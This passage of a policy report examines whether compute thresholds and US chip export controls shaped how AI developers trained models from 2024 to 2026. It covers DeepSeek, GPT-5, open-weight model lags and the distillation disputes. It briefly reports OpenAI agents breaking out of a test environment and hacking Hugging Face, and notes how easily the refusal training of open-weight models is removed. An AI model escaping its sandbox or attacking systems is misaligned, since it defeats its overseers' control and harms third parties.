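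In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Dean Ball had already argued in Hyperdimensional that export controls gave Chinese companies an obvious incentive to use compute efficiently.

The controls explain less about the other methods. Google researchers faced no such shortage when they published GShard, an earlier sparse-expert design that DeepSeek cites. Meta could buy the best chips available and still moved from the dense Llama 3.1 to sparse experts in Llama 4. It had already reduced attention memory in Llama 3.1 by letting several parts of the model share stored results. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3, though DeepSeek went further by showing that the format worked on a very large open-weight model.

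Liang also said in the interview that multi-head latent attention began when a young researcher studied how attention methods had developed and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Liang considered such innovations quite ordinary in the United States. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because they were behind in model design, training and data use. On that account, DeepSeek's efficiency research was partly an attempt to catch up with methods that Western companies already had.

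It is also unclear how short of chips DeepSeek was. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 10,000 A100s. On paper, these had about one and a half times the total 16-bit speed of the H800 cluster that trained V3, but they were older and lacked hardware for 8-bit floating-point training. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If he was right, the V3 cluster was only a small part of the company's supply. DeepSeek could still have had too few chips for its experiments, its customers and a larger training run.

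Commercial pressure also encouraged efficiency. DeepSeek-V2, the first model to combine sparse experts with compressed attention memory, cost users about one seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, and its release in May 2024 started a price war in China. DeepSeek would have wanted lower running costs even with unlimited chips. The company was founded in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier research to compare with its work under them.

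There is therefore good evidence that the controls changed how DeepSeek adapted V3 to its hardware. They probably also made efficiency more urgent in general. The evidence that they caused the whole set of methods is much weaker, since companies with plenty of chips were developing most of the same ideas.

### Later models and looser controls

The shortage affected running models as well as training them. In July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which beat some leading Western models on coding and science tests, then apologised for how slowly it ran. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that limited chips also encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' parameters, because American hosting companies could then serve users on hardware that the developers couldn't buy.

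The controls have changed repeatedly. The White House stopped sales of the H20 in 2025 and allowed them again that July. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for the H200, an improved H100, case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, sales to China couldn't exceed half the number sold to American customers, and each shipment needed independent testing. China also restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

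Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. It announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

Some of the latest Chinese models nevertheless appear to have been trained on Blackwell chips. In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs examined the parameters of published models for traces of the random numbers that training starts with. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Six models released since April, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers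 had disclosed their hardware.

The match shows which kind of chip produced the starting values. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same chips did the training, the researchers said in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. They also couldn't tell where the chips were or whether anyone had broken the law. A developer might have rented them abroad. CSET had identified such rentals as a gap in the rules in 2023, and in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Tom's Hardware said it believed they were still legal. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to restrict such remote access. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

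Other companies seem to depend on older or domestic hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the newest models examined from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi still matched the H100's generation of chips. It also reports that Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own chips.

Liang apparently still considers compute the main constraint. According to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing resources. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, according to the minutes, and had received most of them in the previous two months. That figure is hard to reconcile with Patel's earlier guess, unless it excludes rented chips. Also according to the minutes,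 DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. So by 2026, both a lack of money and the export controls seem to have limited the company. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes.

According to a separate unconfirmed transcript published by The Low Down, Liang argued that American companies haven't developed the same ability to control costs because they haven't needed to. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

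### Why a duty has a weaker effect

A chip limit gives developers a stronger reason to study efficiency than a training-compute threshold does. A developer that can't buy more chips has to use its existing ones better if it wants a stronger model, whereas one facing a threshold can buy more chips, train the stronger model and accept the duties that apply above it.

The two kinds of rule also encourage different research. A chip limit makes every hour of chip time valuable, including time spent on experiments and serving customers, so DeepSeek had good reason to work on number formats, memory and communication. A developer trying only to stay under a compute threshold would have no legal reason to develop something like DualPipe.

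Nvidia's position was closer to that of a developer near a threshold, because a small design change could move its product into a different legal category. But Nvidia stood to lose sales, whereas a developer above the American thresholds can still release its model, and even in the EU it normally keeps access to the market if it meets its obligations. Nvidia's response is therefore better evidence of how developers would respond to a ban on training or release above a certain amount of compute than of how they respond to the reporting duties now in force.

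Under the export controls, Chinese developers could improve efficiency, but they could also rent computing power abroad, smuggle chips or buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Each of these alternatives reduced the pressure to change their research. A rule that doesn't limit how many chips developers can buy should redirect research less than the export controls did.

The controls may still have affected which models the thresholds cover. V3 was trained with about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and nothing in DeepSeek's papers suggests the company was trying to avoid EU duties. If the chip shortage kept the training run small, US export controls helped keep a strong model below the EU's safety threshold.

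## Did regulation or the market cause the turn of 2024 and 2025?

Between September 2024 and August 2025, leading AI developers began to make much of their progress by means other than larger pre-training runs. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 and its six distilled models in January 2025. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A training-compute threshold would encourage all of these changes, which came while governments were writing such thresholds into law.

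| Date | AI development | Law |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | US order sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations |
| June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that beats its larger predecessor on several tests | EU adopts the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | President Trump revokes the US order |
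| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 and OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| March 2026 | Leaked drafts describe Claude Mythos, a model larger than Anthropic's Opus line | |
| August 2026 | | European Commission gains its enforcement powers |

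### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading developer training with less compute than before. Transformer calculates that pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its usual hundredfold increase between GPT generations.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Suppose, in Epoch AI's example, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well, which would cut the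 total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Each RL experiment takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model, and developers need time to design good training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

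Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A compute threshold would also encourage a company to put more of its compute into experiments, which don't count towards a model's total, so the spending figures fit both the regulatory and the market explanation.

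Outsiders don't know whether GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, an estimate based on test scores. The blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26. A comment on *How to update if pre training is dead* implies between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. If the higher figures are right, OpenAI may have moved from above 10^26 to below it with GPT-5. But no American law had a compute threshold when GPT-5 came out. Trump had revoked the federal order seven months earlier, and Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until the following month.

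### The technical and commercial causes

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports by Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their recent large training runs. OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

A shortage of good text may have been one reason for the turn. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought cites court documents from a copyright case against Meta, in which the Llama 3 team called an illegal library of books essential for matching the best models' scores. The public web still held about 30 times as much text as a GPT-4-scale training run needs, so Ord thinks only high-quality text was scarce.

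Other evidence suggests that pre-training still worked. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods changed little in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. tmychow extended the relationship between compute and performance to GPT-4.5 and found that the model did at least as well as predicted. This is compatible with OpenAI's disappointment, because ten times more compute may bring the predicted gain and still be poor value if RL brings a larger gain for much less money. tmychow argues that most frontier models had become smaller than GPT-4 because gains were cheaper elsewhere in training.

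Large models also cost more to run. Understanding AI lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $75 for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, lists OpenAI's prices as $150 for GPT-4.5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Customers have little reason to pay for another large model when a mid-sized one matches last year's large one. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and a year after announcing Ultra, Google had not released a larger model.

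Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but did not release it that year. Understanding AI cites a SemiAnalysis report that the company finished the model, found that it performed well, and used it to generate training data and score outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Epoch AI, however, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as denying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training involved any larger or more expensive model. The two accounts may concern different versions of Sonnet, since Anthropic released an improved one in October 2024. If SemiAnalysis is right, a compute threshold is a poor explanation for withholding Opus. The federal order's notification duty applied to training, so Anthropic would not have avoided it by keeping a finished model private.

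Running costs are probably a weaker explanation for GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into one that was cheap to serve.

Chips were also scarce. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so the company had to train it across several. Final training runs compete with research for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training finished models or serving customers.

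None of these accounts mentions a compute law. A developer that had avoided one would have reason not to mention it, so its silence is only weak evidence that regulation played no part. Epoch AI and tmychow have no such reason, and they can explain the smaller training runs without referring to regulation.

### Timing

If thresholds caused the turn, developers should have changed their methods as the duties' start dates approached, and their training runs should have clustered just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Developers not covered by a law should have changed less, and runs should have grown after a threshold disappeared.

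When OpenAI released o1-preview, the only threshold in force was the federal order's 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could therefore have used about 2.6 times as much compute before it had to report. GPT-4o was also already at almost four times the EU's threshold, and adding RL could only increase the total. According to Epoch AI, the federal order counted post-training too, so moving operations from pre-training to RL would not have lowered the total.

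GPT-5's release came closest to a legal date. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. But the AI Act gives models already on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so a company that wanted to delay those duties would have had good reason to release GPT-5 a week earlier. OpenAI would have had to train GPT-5 with less than half of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the systemic-risk presumption.

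These dates are strong evidence that developers were not reacting to duties already in force. They are weaker evidence that developers were not reacting to duties they could see coming, because a company may finalize its plans for a large training run a year or more before it releases the model.

### Whether models collect below the thresholds

Developers had trained more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The count includes models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. Epoch AI's full list has 33 models, 25 of which have a compute estimate. The table groups those 25 by size.

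| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
| 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 |

Models do not cluster just below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The highest estimate below it is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and the lowest above it is 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4.

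The list leaves out models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it can't show directly whether developers stopped just short of it. If they had, few models should appear just above it. Six of the 25 have totals no more than 20% above the threshold. For one of the six, Inflection-2.5, the developer's statements implied about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI assumed 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

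Errors in the estimates could hide a cluster. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would make a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP appear to have used either 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 25 estimates as high-precision. None of the nine lies between 5.2 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26, but nine models are too few to rule out avoidance by one or two companies.

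Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently place there, compared with nine just above the threshold. This difference is weak evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold. Some of the 22 are on the list because Epoch AI knows too little about them, and smaller models are more common anyway because more companies can afford them. To find avoidance, a researcher would need reliable totals on both sides of the threshold and a sudden drop in the number of models at that point.

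Most of these models also came out before the EU's duties applied, so the list is most useful as a baseline for how training compute was distributed, to compare with models from 2026 and later. Epoch AI has also forecast how many models will pass various thresholds, and warns that regulators will have to either cope with a large number or raise the threshold. If fewer models pass than forecast, developers may be avoiding the thresholds, but slower growth in training runs would have the same effect.

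### Developers inside and outside a law's reach

The federal order didn't apply to DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. So a developer could adopt reasoning models without being subject to the order. But DeepSeek could copy the general idea from OpenAI, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's motives from DeepSeek's decision.

The size of the Chinese models is also hard to explain by thresholds. The comment in *How to update if pre training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 each used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about one thirty-third of the American one. A developer trying to stay just within the law could have used much more, while limited access to chips gives these companies an obvious reason to use less. By Epoch AI's estimates, other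 Chinese developers exceeded the EU's threshold, including ByteDance with Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25 FLOP) and Zhipu with GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP).

The French company Mistral AI provides a better test, because the EU is its home market and its models were close to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could have kept its next large model below 10^25 by using slightly less compute, but Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, used about 2.1 × 10^25. The EU had adopted the AI Act the month before, and its negotiators had agreed on the 10^25 figure in December 2023. Both estimates are low-precision and this is only one company, but it increased its compute when avoiding the threshold would have required a reduction.

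Comparing developers by location has since become harder because EU and state laws apply to any company that sells in their markets. Few leading developers remain outside these laws to serve as a comparison group.

### What happened when the US order ended

Trump revoked the federal order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. If the order had been keeping training runs below 10^26 operations, some developer would probably have exceeded that threshold soon afterwards.

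xAI seems to have done so before the revocation. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI, estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and xAI's statements about its earlier models. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need about four and a half months for the run. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so it must have done most of the training while the order was in force. It probably started before the presidential election of November 2024, when it couldn't have known that the order would end. A threshold that required reports didn't stop a company that wanted a larger model from using more than four times the limit.

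OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, too soon after the revocation for the change to have affected the size of its training run. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, probably used less compute. Anthropic may have exceeded the old threshold of 10^26 with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for that model is 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

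If the order had been holding back the whole industry, its revocation would have had a visible effect, but a small effect on one developer couldn't have been detected. The order's duties were light, large training runs take months to plan, and reasoning methods were spreading at the same time.

### Larger models return in 2026

SB 53 brought back an American threshold on January 1, 2026. The evidence since then points to larger models, whereas developers avoiding the threshold would be expected to make their training runs smaller or disguise them better. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft announcements, accidentally made public that March, according to which Anthropic had finished training a model that was larger than its Opus models and very expensive to serve. OpenAI had reportedly finished pre-training a major model code-named Spud.

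In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted a return to larger training runs for reasons unrelated to the law. It expected that OpenAI would soon be unable to keep scaling post-training without a large increase in total training compute, and that the company would soon have many more chips. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of data or RL tasks could delay this.

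The leaked drafts give no compute total, and a larger model doesn't always take more compute to train. Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The company may have stayed below that threshold to avoid the rules, but its support for a lower threshold makes this unlikely. Totals for individual models would help test this. Several models at around 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would suggest that Anthropic had planned them around the threshold, while totals scattered between 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 would suggest that it hadn't.

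California also gave developers less reason to fear crossing the compute threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in the EU, but warns that future ones may not be.

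It is too early to look for effects of EU enforcement. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, and developers planned most of that year's models before then. Any effect should appear first in models released in 2027, especially those from companies planning training runs slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

Developers sometimes change their training plans for reasons other than cost. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and control systems, and moved more than 100 specialists into safety work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also asked the US government to require similar restrictions, including pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. A delay doesn't reduce a model's training compute,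 so it doesn't help Anthropic avoid a compute threshold.

### Whether developers were preparing for future rules

Developers may have acted on the rules they expected. By the end of 2023 they knew that the United States had chosen a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and that the EU intended to use 10^25. In 2024 they argued over SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties than any threshold law then in force. A company that invested in RL and efficiency because it expected such rules would have done so before any duty began. If it aimed to stay well below the thresholds, its models wouldn't cluster just under them, and the end of the US executive order might hardly have changed its plans.

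An explanation that fits almost any set of dates needs direct evidence. The best evidence would be internal planning documents in which a developer cites a legal threshold as a reason for the size of a training run. Internal records sometimes become public through lawsuits, as the Llama 3 team's messages did in the copyright case. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That case could also produce internal records, although they would more likely concern security than compute budgets. Former employees could also say whether anyone discussed the thresholds when planning a run.

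Another sign of regulatory influence would be a change of plan after surprising legal news. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 meant developers could expect fewer duties in California. OpenAI was clearly paying attention, since it had opposed California's legislation that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If fear of the bill had kept its training runs small, the veto gave it a reason to make them larger. Yet its next major model after GPT-4.5 used less training compute. The competing explanations already account for that choice, so the response to the veto doesn't support the idea that regulation had influenced OpenAI earlier, though it doesn't rule it out.

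Engadget reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while frontier models are still in training or under evaluation. This request doesn't suggest that OpenAI planned to avoid the law by staying under 10^26 operations, even if the company was trying to shape rules it considered inevitable after the Hugging Face attack.

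The rules that developers can now expect also give them less reason to train smaller models. In November 2026 an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended independent audits, emergency shutdown orders and a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to CalMatters, it also proposed that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and that the government be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. A company couldn't avoid the last two measures by moving compute from a final training run into automated research, and might attract more attention by doing so.

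The developers most likely to have cut training compute in anticipation of the rules are start-ups that expected to reach 10^25 FLOP in 2025 or 2026, and outsiders know least about them. If one of them cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would at best appear among the 22 that Epoch AI can't confidently place above or below 10^25 FLOP. Public data wouldn't show whether the start-up made the cut because of the rules or because it had run out of money.

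## What spreads when capable models fall below the line

Market pressure explains most of the shift towards cheaper training, but regulators still face some strong models below the thresholds. Such a model costs less to train, so more developers can make one. If it is also small, people can run it on modest hardware. If its developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can copy the model, and it can't be recalled.

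People who worry about proliferation expect these properties to appear together in models that carry few legal duties, because the EU's heavier duties and the American state laws normally apply only above a threshold.

The concern is mostly about open-weight models, because low training compute doesn't by itself make a model spread. The Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with less than 10^26 FLOP run on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can still monitor or withdraw them.

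### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures give lags of three to seven months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the blogger yaroslavvb used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the same model with one about six months older.

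In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first public comparison of open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, and estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October, of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

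| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Overall capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI |
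| Simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber version of the ECI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the cyber gap has widened since July. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results.

Public tests that the best models have nearly mastered can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. But on a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

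### Which of these models are below the threshold

Eight of the open-weight models in Epoch AI's table have compute estimates between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the EU's threshold. The strongest, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier, but its compute was speculatively estimated at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

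Better training methods alone would not explain that difference, because efficiency improves only about 2.3-fold in that time at the sixfold yearly rate. Distillation or an error in the estimate for GPT-5 may account for some of the rest.

The table has no compute estimates for newer models such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, so some of the strongest open models of late 2026, including those in the cyber tests, may have crossed the EU's threshold.

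### What hardware they need

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

A more recent example is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. In Epoch AI's table it scores 144.9, against 144.7 for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model when it came out six months earlier. Qwen's score is uncertain, with a range from 141.0 to 151.4. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model of this size takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Compressing it that far could reduce its quality, and Epoch AI's score is for the version that Alibaba hosts.

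A model small enough to run on a home computer, such as Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, would need hundreds of trillions of training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold. A threshold anywhere near its present level will therefore almost never cover such a model.

The leading open models need more hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. This limits who can run the models privately more than who can use them, because people can also pay a hosting company by the token at low prices. AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

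### What happens to the safeguards

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

CAISI's tests measured how GLM-5.2 behaves before anyone tampers with it. The model refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though the test didn't check whether the answers were right. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since someone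 running it on their own machines can bypass its safeguards entirely.

Distillation may weaken safeguards in another way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to retain the teacher's protections. This is a reasonable inference, because a student model learns from the examples its developer selects, and a set of solved maths and coding problems contains few refusals to imitate. But the developer can add refusals or do its own safety training afterwards. US agencies have accused Z.ai of distilling American models, but CAISI's results can't separate the effect of any distillation from that of Z.ai's own decisions about safety.

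### The accusations of 2026

Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the major companies commonly distil their own models, as do outside researchers. The dispute is about companies that do it covertly, on a large scale and against the terms of service.

In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. Anthropic made its own accusation the same month. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation campaign. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the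 September figures for five of them.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic alleges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million, through about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million, through more than 25,000 accounts | Uren |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | EconoTimes |
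| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | EconoTimes |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | EconoTimes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | EconoTimes |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | EconoTimes |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. If the figures are right, there were more than enough exchanges for distillation, since DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with only about 800,000 examples. But an exchange isn't the same as a training example, and outsiders don't know how many exchanges the companies used. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude through intermediaries, some of whom sell records of the conversations to model developers. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed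 to Chinese AI as a whole.

Counting the compute used to generate the harvested text would hardly change a model's legal total. Assuming 5,000 tokens of output per exchange and 100 billion active parameters for Claude, generating all 151 million exchanges would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.5% of the EU's threshold.

The accused governments and companies have mostly denied wrongdoing or defended the method. In an April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused mainly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and China's Ministry of Commerce later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng,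 a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training.

The US government's response has been cautious. In its April plan, it promised to share information, develop best practices and explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Uren writes that in June the Commerce Department was due to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens since at least late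 2024. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that later that month China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

Technical defences may achieve more. Anthropic claims, according to EconoTimes, that new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and developers can still use the text they already have.

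### The case for open models

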